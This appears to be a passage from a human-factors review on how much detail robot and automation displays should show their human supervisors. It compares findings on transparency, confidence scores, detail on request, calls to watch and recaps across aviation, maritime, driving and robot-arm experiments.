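| Average | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary | Overall effect of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
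| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 | p < 0.001 |
| Responding to lights (out of 100) | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 | p = 0.001 |
| Perception (out of 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 | p = 0.20 |
| Comprehension (out of 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 | p = 0.006 |
| Projection (out of 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 | p < 0.001 |
| Workload rated during the session (1 to 10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 | p = 0.56 |
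| Workload rated afterwards (out of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 | p = 0.77 |

With the panel, pilots were better at multitasking and much better at projection. Vogl and colleagues report three losses, but only the loss in comprehension appears in the averages.

Vogl and colleagues may have made the mistake by reading their combined scores backwards. Before testing for differences, they condensed their measures with principal component analysis, which does not fix which end of a score is the good one. Sessions without the panel scored higher on their summary score for awareness, but a higher projection result lowered that score, so it fits the averages better than it fits their conclusion. They also credit both displays with supporting projection in one paragraph of that conclusion. Unless the printed averages are wrong, the experiment is much weaker evidence against the panel than the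 paper's recommendations imply.

The gain in projection may not mean much either. One question was how many seconds remained until the next workload rating. The panel's moving plot may have helped pilots keep track of time, which is different from predicting what the automation would do.

The loss in comprehension is more convincing and came mostly from the forced sessions, where the average score fell from 0.70 without the panel to 0.57 with it. In the voluntary sessions, it fell from 0.85 to 0.82. One question asked which tasks the software had recently automated. Pilots who had flipped the switches themselves would remember that easily. Pilots in the forced sessions had to notice each change, and may have been looking at the panel when it happened.

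The eye-tracking data fit this explanation. With the panel, pilots looked back less often at both the drifting circle (an average rate of 2.9 instead of 3.6) and the fuel tanks (2.1 instead of 2.4). Their scores on those two tasks did not change significantly, though, so they apparently didn't need to look as often.

Letting pilots decide when to take over had clearer benefits. They averaged 69 out of 100 on the radio task in voluntary sessions and 44 in forced ones. In voluntary sessions they also spent 13% of their viewing time checking the fuel task while the software was running it, compared with 26% in forced ones, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as a sign of trust. A robot's supervisor usually can't choose when to take over, so may not get these benefits.

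Her situation differs from the pilots' in other ways. The pilots did most of the work by hand and left tasks to the automation only 6% to 15% of the time. The software took over a task when the pilot was busy and returned it when the pilot had time, and nobody had to work out why a machine was failing. A robot, however, asks for help because something has gone wrong, however busy its supervisor is. The simulator was also simple. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) describes its tasks as easy for non-pilots to understand and perform.

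### One box or a box around everything

An experiment with a real robot arm found no clear harm from extra detail, but people wanted less of it when the scene was crowded. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare and colleagues had 25 people steer the arm with a joystick while software guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. The arm followed a weighted average of the two commands:

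arm's movement = (1 − α) × person's command + α × software's command

The weight α is between 0 and 1 and rises with the software's confidence in its guess. If the software confidently picks the wrong object, the arm pulls away from where the person is steering. Knowing the current guess lets the person correct it early.

Belsare and colleagues compared four ways of showing the guess with help that came without feedback. People also steered the arm without any help. The study had two tasks. In the shelving task, people put drinks and mustard bottles on a two-level shelf. In the sorting task, they picked three pieces of recycling out of six objects on a cluttered table. After each task, they chose the version they liked best.

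| Version | What the person saw or heard | Favourite for shelving | Favourite for sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse visual | A box around the object the software had picked | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | A box around every candidate, with its name, a confidence score and a colour from red to green | 52% | 16% |
| Sparse speech | The object's name, whenever the guess changed | 12% | 16% |
| Rich speech | The name and confidence score of every candidate above 40% | 0% | 8% |
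| Help without feedback | Nothing about the guess | 8% | 4% |
| Joystick only | Nothing, as there was no guess | 4% | 8% |

All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time in which the guess matched what the person wanted. They also made the guess change less often, which Belsare and colleagues take as a sign that people had less to correct. None of the four was significantly better than the others on either measure, so showing the other candidates and their scores added no reliable benefit over showing a single box.

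Extra detail didn't reliably increase trust either. Only the single box in the sorting task raised trust significantly, to an average of 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for help without feedback.

The number of items on each display helps explain why people's favourites changed. With six objects on the table, the rich display could show six boxes, six names and six scores, while the sparse one showed a single box. One person said the confidence numbers had helped them follow the robot's thinking during shelving, but they didn't even look at the numbers or labels during sorting.

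These are preferences from a small group. The number of people who liked the rich visual display best fell from 13 to four. Belsare and colleagues did not use freeze probes or measure workload, so the result does not show that people understood less with the rich display. The participants were also steering all the time, whereas a supervisor who is only watching has more time to read six scores but less immediate use for them.

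The spoken feedback shows why counting items is not enough. At most two candidates can have a confidence above 40% at once, so the rich version never named more than two objects. Yet nobody chose it as their favourite for shelving, and one person found it too distracting to concentrate on the task. Belsare and colleagues' example, covering a bottle and a cup, is 21 words long. At a typical speaking rate of 150 words a minute, it would last about eight seconds, which is all the time available in the storeroom.

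Speech is also a poor way to report changing estimates. A person can glance at a number on a screen when they need it and ignore the values in between, but they hear every spoken update. In the storeroom, reading out each new chance of success would mean four announcements about one bottle within 14 seconds, and the supervisor may be overseeing five other robots.

### When more detail helps

The best evidence for showing detail comes from a simulation in which people had only one decision to make at a time. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. The weight of each factor varied between missions, and conditions such as rain could change the figures. Software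 recommended a vehicle, correctly 75% of the time, and the students had up to 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle.

Each participant used one display for half the missions and a second display for the other half. Both showed a map, the vehicles' figures and the weights, so even the simpler display was fairly full. Its table had taller rows for the factors that the software weighted more heavily. The fuller display also labelled each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each factor. Its three bar charts showed how the software had calculated its scores, which conditions it had counted and how much each had added or subtracted. A green border marked the better vehicle in each chart.

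With the fuller display, students made more accurate decisions, reached correct ones faster, and reported a lower workload. They also rated the software as more trustworthy and easier to use. The extra charts probably saved effort by showing the results of arithmetic that students would otherwise have done in their heads. Adding items to a screen can therefore reduce workload if each one replaces a harder mental step.

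This setting was favourable because the students had no second task and the situation did not change while they read. Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that it lacked the complexity and multitasking of real vehicle management. The experiment also did not measure situation awareness, so the gains in decisions are not direct evidence of better understanding.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues measured the awareness of 34 professional navigators as they interpreted a display from a system that steers a ship clear of collisions. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, half simple and half complex, with four levels of transparency. More transparency improved their awareness without increasing their workload, but they took longer to understand the system's decision when the display also showed the reasoning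 behind it.

An earlier paper by the same group, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues' *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, describes such a display in three layers. The most basic version is a radar screen with the ship's planned track and next action, such as a 12-degree turn to starboard. To explain the plan, a second layer colours the ships that the system classifies as a risk, labels the type of encounter, and marks where there is room to manoeuvre. A third layer identifies every other ship and shows the condition of the sensors. The researchers put the decision in the basic version because they expected supervisors to want to know first whether the system can avoid a collision at all. They also expected that showing everything at once would overload people.

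The experiment gave only limited support to that fear, since workload did not rise with transparency. In complex situations, navigators had poorer awareness, a higher workload and slower responses at every level of transparency. But transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity on comprehension, so navigators could still understand the system's reasoning in difficult traffic.

In the recycling task, people instead wanted less detail in the harder scene, perhaps because the two experiments made their tasks harder in different ways. In the ship displays, "complex" meant that obstacles limited where the ship could turn, regardless of how many other ships there were. The recycling table was complex because it had more objects on it. Reasons may be most useful when a decision is hard to follow, and least welcome when there is already a lot to look at. Showing a robot's reasoning would make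 sense when it is choosing between two awkward grasps on an otherwise empty shelf, but might not when it is reaching into a full one.

The slower reading also matters more for a robot. Each step of the planned track on the ship display covers six minutes, so a few extra seconds would rarely matter there, but they could use up most of the time available in the storeroom. The navigators were interpreting the system's plans and did not have to take control before a deadline, so the experiment does not show whether better awareness would have made up for the slower reading.

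Another ship study, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues' *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (2024), found less consistent benefits. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen, but extra layers did not improve every level of awareness. Madsen and colleagues also noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

### Why people agree more when software gives its reasons

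The students choosing uncrewed vehicles also became more inclined to agree with the software when they saw its reasoning. They accepted more of its correct advice but did not get better at rejecting its mistakes.

Accuracy and this bias can increase together. Suppose, for example, that the software gives 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right and 25 are wrong.

| | Simpler display | Fuller display |
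|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 of 75 | 66 of 75 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 15 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Correct decisions | 75 of 100 | 81 of 100 |

Tatasciore and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory, a standard way of separating how well people can tell things apart from which answer they favour. Let *H* be the share of right advice that people accept and *F* the share of wrong advice that they accept. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve:

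sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

In the example, *H* rises from 0.80 to 0.88 while *F* stays at 0.40. Sensitivity increases from 1.09 to 1.43, so people are better at telling right advice from wrong. Bias changes from −0.29 to −0.46, which means a stronger inclination to agree. This stronger inclination doesn't have to mean that people accept more wrong advice, since the rate at which they accept it, *F*, is unchanged here.

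That is roughly what happened in the real experiment, but the outcome can be worse. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people with a more transparent display rejected wrong advice less often and were worse at telling right advice from wrong.

It is surprising that students didn't catch more mistakes, because the evidence was on the screen. The rain symbol was missing from the chart when the software overlooked the rain, and the number was wrong when it miscalculated the effect. To notice either mistake, students had to compare the chart with the map, and most of the time this would only have confirmed that the advice was right. People tend to look where they expect to learn something useful, so the more reliable the software is, the less reason they have to check it.

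Gegoff and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, told people beforehand how reliable the software advising them would be. Seeing more of the software's reasoning helped people reject wrong advice when they expected it to be less reliable, but did not stop them from accepting its mistakes when they expected it to be highly reliable. This is a problem for robot supervision, because the robots that people can leave alone are the reliable ones.

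The design of the display may also contribute. A green border around the better vehicle is quick to read, but it shows only the software's conclusion, and checking the numbers behind it takes longer. In the storeroom, the robot that has gripped only the loose cap might show "firm hold", "force normal" and "95% chance of success". All three come from the same misleading force reading, so together they are no better evidence than one alone. A supervisor could still easily find three messages more convincing than one and skip the camera view.

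Following a system's advice more often can be an improvement if people were previously ignoring good advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) describe an earlier study in which students followed advice on steering a ship 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. In a new experiment, they told 72 students in advance which factors the software considered, including the rule that a ship giving way should pass behind the other. These students followed the advice more often and steered more safely than those in the earlier study.

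The comparison is confounded because Pharmer and colleagues had also changed the software to take that rule into account. But it suggests a way to explain a machine without adding anything to the screen. A supervisor could learn during training that the robot estimates its grip only from force, and would then know to check the camera whenever a bottle has a loose cap.

### Does a confidence score earn its place?

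Many robot display designs include a confidence score, such as the storeroom's chance of success. When the score accompanies advice, it seems to help less than one would expect from its popularity.

Half the students in the uncrewed-vehicle experiment also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% or 60%. This made no overall difference to their accuracy, speed or workload. They did use the information, rejecting more advice when the software was only somewhat confident. This helped them avoid mistakes, but it also led them to reject more advice that was right, and they made slower decisions in those missions. Pharmer and colleagues found no benefit from confidence estimates in a second ship-steering experiment either.

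A score is more useful the more it should change what people do. Advice that is right 60% of the time is still worth following if people have nothing better to go on. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on aircraft icing, in which confidence information helped pilots avoid following bad advice. Low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting it. A score that drops only when the robot is probably about to fail is therefore more useful than one that often wavers between 60% and 90%.

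These experiments concern separate decisions. During a task, a falling score can also give an early warning, as the bars in the driving simulators did, although a timely alert might work as well.

### What makes extra detail costly

A permanent display most plausibly causes trouble by competing with other tasks for attention. The Army pilots looked at their other tasks less often when they had the extra panel. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, transparency about individual automated components helped nuclear operators, but the same benefits did not appear in an experiment where automation ran the plant and had its own screens. Both the panel and these screens were separate displays, so reading them meant looking away from something else. The ship display put most of its reasoning on the radar picture, which may be one reason it did not increase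 workload.

Some kinds of information, however, stay just as useful when people have a second task. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that in some experiments where graded alarms helped people, those people also had other work to do. Someone with little time to check advice may depend more on a short cue about whether to trust it. A busy supervisor might therefore benefit from a "grip uncertain" label, but not from a chart of how the software calculated the uncertainty.

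Gegoff and colleagues report that in most studies, showing more of the reasoning sped up decisions or left their speed unchanged. The navigators were an exception, taking longer to understand a decision when they could see the reasons for it. A designer should therefore not assume that an extra line of explanation takes no extra time just because people report no extra workload.

A rough calculation can turn this into a limit for a particular workstation. Suppose a supervisor looks at each robot for three seconds and needs half a second to find and read an item. She can read six items before moving on. If two of them are numbers she must compare with the camera view, and each comparison takes a full second, she can read only four. During the eight-second takeover, she might spend four seconds reading and four acting, which allows eight simple items. These times are invented, but a display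 designer could measure the real ones. A fixed limit would be misleading, because the same screen can be manageable with three robots and too full with ten.

The limit also differs between people. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), people chose between uncrewed vehicles using automated advice with no, medium or high transparency. More transparency improved their use of the advice only if they were good at controlling their attention. A display that works well in a test with selected operators may therefore be too detailed for some of its eventual users.

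## Do mixed designs keep the advantages of both?

Some mixed designs keep many of the advantages of both. In a driving simulator, people who were asked to watch the road before any request to take over could play games for most of the drive, and they still braked sooner than with a takeover request alone. Designs that show details only when people open them have worked less well, partly because people often don't open them. Failures that the robot doesn't report remain a problem for every mixed design, unless something other than the robot's own judgement prompts the supervisor to look.

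The storeroom screen could mix the two designs in several ways. It could show one permanent status line, such as "restocking trolley, grip firm", and open the camera views and force gauge when the supervisor clicks on it. It could chime at second 4, when the bottle first slips, to alert her to watch, and sound the alarm only at second 18. It could add or remove detail automatically as the risk or her workload changes. Or it could keep a short record of recent events for her to read when she returns to the screen.

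These designs differ in whether the supervisor or the software has to notice a problem first. The supervisor has to suspect one if the detail opens only on request, while the software has to detect one if a chime or an expanding display is meant to alert her. A record helps only once she is looking.

### Detail on request

*Progressive Disclosure* (2018) sets out the principle behind the status line, which is to give a brief explanation first and more only when the user asks. This is much like how people explain things to each other, and it spares users explanations they don't want. Vogl and colleagues likewise recommended offering their workload panel on demand.

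In *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of explaining software's reasoning in a simulation with several uncrewed vehicles. In one version, people could ask for the parts they wanted. In the other, they had to step through the explanation in a fixed order. People trusted the software more when they could choose, and they performed as well or better.

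An earlier paper by the same group, in the workshop proceedings *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (Madumal, Singh and colleagues, 2018), gives figures for 36 students who had to keep watch over sites on land and at sea. The software suggested two plans, and the students chose the better one or rejected both. Separate tabs held the facts the software had used, what it had inferred from them and what it predicted.

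| | Detail on request | Fixed order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 55.0% | 50.6% | p = 0.31 |
| Response time (lower is faster) | 55.5 | 65.0 | p = 0.04 |
| Trust | 4.04 | 3.66 | p = 0.01 |
| Usability | 2.23 | 2.13 | p = 0.25 |

Students who could choose responded about 15% faster, with no reliable change in accuracy. The paper also concludes that choice reduced their workload, but reports no measure of workload.

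The experiment did not compare detail on request with a permanent display, because neither version kept the whole explanation in view. People can skip parts of a permanent display by not looking at them. The fixed order prevented students from skipping parts, and that alone may have slowed them down. The result is a better argument against requiring a supervisor to go through a set briefing at the handover than against showing her the force gauge all the time.

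### Why people leave the detail closed

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed displays with ones that let people choose when to ask for information. The task was nearly the same as in the earlier experiment where students chose between two uncrewed vehicles, and the software's advice was right 80% of the time. The researchers expected choice to help because people who ask for information presumably value it, and so may read it more carefully.

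In the first experiment, 73 students looked at each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty, and then picked the simpler or the fuller display. In the second, 88 students started with the simpler display and could click for the fuller one at any time. Students chose the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. About a fifth of them never chose it. In Vered and colleagues' study, participants asked for detail on 68% of trials.

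The students in the first experiment mostly wanted detail for missions that looked hard. They rated the missions where they wanted it 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the others. A wrong choice on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus, but they did not open the detail significantly more often on high-risk missions (40%) than on low-risk ones (37%).

Students were no better at telling right advice from wrong when they could choose the display than with either fixed display. In the first experiment, they accepted 91% of the right advice when they could choose and 88% with the simpler display, but they did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice. They also reported a higher workload when they could choose in the first experiment, but not in the second.

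However, the fuller display did not significantly improve this ability in either experiment, even when everyone had to use it, so there was little benefit that making it optional could preserve. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled these results with four earlier experiments, the fuller display did help, again because people accepted more of the right advice. They could not tell whether opening the detail had helped on the missions where students chose it, since those missions were probably harder to begin with.

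A more basic weakness of letting people choose when to see the detail is that they must suspect a problem before they ask about it. A mission can look hard because several conditions affect the vehicles, but the software can also overlook the rain on a mission that looks easy. Each student could choose whether to open the detail on 50 missions, and the advice was wrong on about ten of them. If students opened it on 41% of missions whether or not the advice was wrong, they would have seen it for only about four of those ten mistakes. Tatasciore and colleagues add that people may misjudge how hard a task is or how well they are doing, and that they tend to avoid the extra reading.

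In the storeroom, the status line would have to give the supervisor a reason to click. "Grip tightened twice" might, but "grip firm" would not, and the robot holding only the loose cap would show "grip firm" throughout. A percentage might not be enough either, since confidence information did not make decisions more accurate in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. The supervisor also has to become suspicious in time. The students had up to 30 seconds for each decision and nothing else to do, but she may be busy with five other robots.

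### A call to watch before the call to take over

With a staged design, the supervisor doesn't have to work out when to look. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, tested one with 38 drivers who played Angry Birds or Candy Crush while a simulated car drove itself through a town. Twelve seconds before each zebra crossing, the car sounded a gong and said "Please monitor". If pedestrians stepped out, a takeover request followed seven seconds later, leaving five seconds to avoid hitting them. If nobody crossed, the car cancelled the monitoring request and drove on. The same drivers also tried a version with only the takeover request, which also gave them five seconds to act.

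| | Call to watch, then takeover request | Takeover request alone |
|---|---|---|
| Already looking at the road when the request came | 61 of 68 cases | 15 of 67 cases |
| Hand on the wheel, on average | 0.4 seconds before the request | 2.6 seconds after it |
| First braking, on average | 1.86 seconds after the request | 2.30 seconds after it |
| Shortest time to collision, on average | 2.83 seconds | 2.56 seconds |
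| Rated workload (out of 100) | 20.6 | 26.5 |

Away from the crossings, drivers looked at the road 18% of the time with the call and 16% without it, so the call did not take away their free time. Of the 38 drivers, 31 preferred the version with the call.

The call to watch gave drivers seven more seconds of notice, which could explain the whole benefit. An earlier takeover request would have given them the same notice, but it would have made them take control at every crossing, although pedestrians appeared at only two in five. With the call to watch, drivers braked only once in the 114 cases where nobody crossed. A call to watch can therefore come earlier than a takeover request, because a false one disrupts driving less.

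The time still adds up for someone supervising several robots. If each of six robots called for attention once every five minutes and each call took 15 seconds, the supervisor would spend 18 minutes of every hour responding. That is much less than watching continuously, but it means 72 interruptions an hour. Lu and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Tijerina and colleagues in which people relied less on an uncertainty notice after it had often appeared and no problem had followed.

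Lu and colleagues also tested a silent failure. In the last drive, the car signalled drivers to pay attention and pedestrians stepped out, but no takeover request followed. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians, although they had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. All three said afterwards that they had been relying on a takeover request. On average, drivers braked later and harder than when the request came.

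Even so, 35 of the 38 avoided a collision, a far better result than in the Iowa experiment's silent failures. The comparison is loose, because a pedestrian on a crossing is easier to recognise than a car drifting out of its lane, and these drivers had already met pedestrians at four crossings. But Lu and colleagues also designed the call to depend on a map, so that it would come even if the sensors missed the pedestrians, whereas the Iowa design depended on the car's own confidence.

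A robot could call its supervisor before certain tasks, such as lifting glass, instead of waiting for its sensors to detect a slip. She would also need to know that a request to watch means watching the task rather than waiting for an alarm.

### Matching the call to what the person is doing

An early call is useful only if the person notices it. *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA* (Pakdamanian, Kraus and colleagues, 2022) matched the form of the warning to the driver's activity. Drivers got a text message while playing a phone game, a vibration in the seat while watching a film, a spoken message while reading aloud, and a sign on the windscreen while talking to a passenger. In a second session, they got a spoken warning whatever they were doing. Both kinds of warning came about 40 seconds before a takeover request.

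With the matched warnings, the 19 drivers analysed took over faster, strayed less from their lane and rated the drive as demanding less attention. More of them looked at the road after a matched warning, but more stayed attentive after taking control in the session with spoken warnings. Measures of heart rate and skin conductance did not differ significantly.

Everyone got an early warning in both sessions, so the experiment shows the value of choosing a suitable form of warning but can't show whether warning people early helps. The warnings only told drivers to pay attention. In interviews, drivers wanted to know why the warning had come, and one said the vibration gave no idea of what to do. A call to watch the storeroom robot could include a reason, such as "wet bottle, shelf 2".

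Pakdamanian and colleagues could warn drivers 40 seconds ahead because they had programmed the takeover requests in advance. In the storeroom, a warning that early would have to come before the robot had picked up the bottle.

### Displays that change by themselves

A display could also automatically adjust how much it shows. *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* (Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues, 2025) reviews this kind of design. The driving experiments above tested two possible triggers, the car's location and the driver's activity, but used them to control a warning rather than the amount of detail on a permanent display.

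Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, propose adapting the takeover request to the hazard, the surroundings and the driver's state. In two simulator studies, with 37 and 29 people, they varied how long drivers had to take over (4, 8 or 12 seconds) and whether the warning appeared in the driver's line of sight or on a tablet beside the wheel. They used the results to suggest rules for an adaptive system, such as allowing more time and showing the warning on the windscreen when the event is not dangerous but the surroundings are complex. Because they set the timing and position themselves, the studies do not show how well a car would choose them.

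A wrong trigger can do harm in two ways. If the display expands without good reason, it interrupts the supervisor and she learns to ignore it. If it fails to expand, she is no better off than with the grey tile, and may be worse off if she takes the small display as a sign that all is well.

Workload is hard to detect from behaviour alone. *When Context Dominates* (2026) reports that drivers can seem to perform adequately under a high mental load, and recommends also measuring signals such as heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity. A system that judged the storeroom supervisor's workload only by how quickly she answered alarms might add detail to her screen when she was barely keeping up.

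Risk and workload can also call for opposite changes. If two robots start to fail at once, the risk is a reason to show more about each, but the supervisor may be too busy to take in the extra information. A display that responded only to workload could hide the force gauge just as the bottle began to slip. The designer has to decide which trigger takes priority, and the supervisor needs a way to override it.

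### A record for someone coming back

The simplest record is a list of changes, like the one that helped people catch up on aircraft they had stopped watching. Wark and colleagues describe a more ambitious version in the proceedings collected by Madumal and colleagues. The system, AIM, lets one person supervise more than a dozen uncrewed vehicles. It records which information led to which decision, so it can trace, for instance, how a new intelligence report changed an aircraft's task. It then notifies the operator that an explanation is ready. A virtual presenter describes the events in order while a map shows where they happened. The level of detail depends on what the operator already knows and how busy they are. The paper reports no test of whether operators understood more.

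Andersson and Othman (2026) tested a simple record with 33 participants in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology. The participants watched videos of a ground robot carrying supplies while a drone flew about ten seconds ahead. The robot sometimes stopped near a parked truck or a pile of logs and asked whether it should continue or the person should take over. At that point, the drone's live view changed to a "recap", a still picture of the place from the drone's earlier view.

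In the conditions analysed, the ground robot's camera always showed a clear path, but in half the cases the recap showed the truck or logs blocking it. People took over in 31.8% of the cases where the views conflicted and 7.6% of those where they agreed. They did not take significantly longer to decide when the views conflicted. An old picture can therefore lead people to intervene even when a live view shows the way is clear.

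Several people were unsure how old the recap was, and two thought the drone was following the robot instead of flying ahead of it. Yet only three said they would have preferred a system without the drone's view, and most of the others liked being able to plan ahead.

Every group got a recap, so the experiment cannot show whether the recap itself helped. A production error also made the recap appear four to seven seconds before the request in three of the four main types of video, which gave people an early warning. People never drove the robot, since each video ended with their decision.

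Andersson and Othman proposed several remedies that they did not test: an indicator of the time gap between the drone's and robot's views, a wheel for moving back and forth through the drone's footage, a map icon showing where each picture comes from, and a second screen. The time indicator directly addresses the participants' confusion. It would also be easy to add to the storeroom record, where "grip tightened 9 seconds ago" would be harder to mistake for the current state than "grip tightened".

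### What each mixture leaves unsolved

| Mixture | Weakness it reduces | Weakness it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Status line with detail on request | The clutter of a permanent display | The supervisor has to suspect a problem before she looks |
| Call to watch, then takeover request | The need to watch all the time, and the cold start at handover | False calls interrupt other work, and people may wait for the second call |
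| Detail that expands by itself | Clutter while nothing is wrong, and time lost opening views | A wrong trigger hides what matters or adds detail at a bad time |
| Record of recent changes | Lost awareness after an interruption | The record goes out of date and does not make anyone look |

Most versions of these designs would fail to reveal the loose bottle cap, because the force sensor registers a firm grip. The status line would show that grip as firm, a trigger based on the robot's confidence would never fire, and a record of the gripper's force would look normal. Replacing a permanent camera view with one of these designs could therefore make this failure harder to catch.

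To catch the failure, the supervisor needs evidence from a source other than the force sensor, and a reason to check it even when the robot has detected no fault. A call to watch could provide both if the robot issued it before lifting any capped bottle and opened the camera view at the same time. But somebody would first have to realise that caps can come loose, and the robot would still issue no call for a failure that nobody had foreseen.
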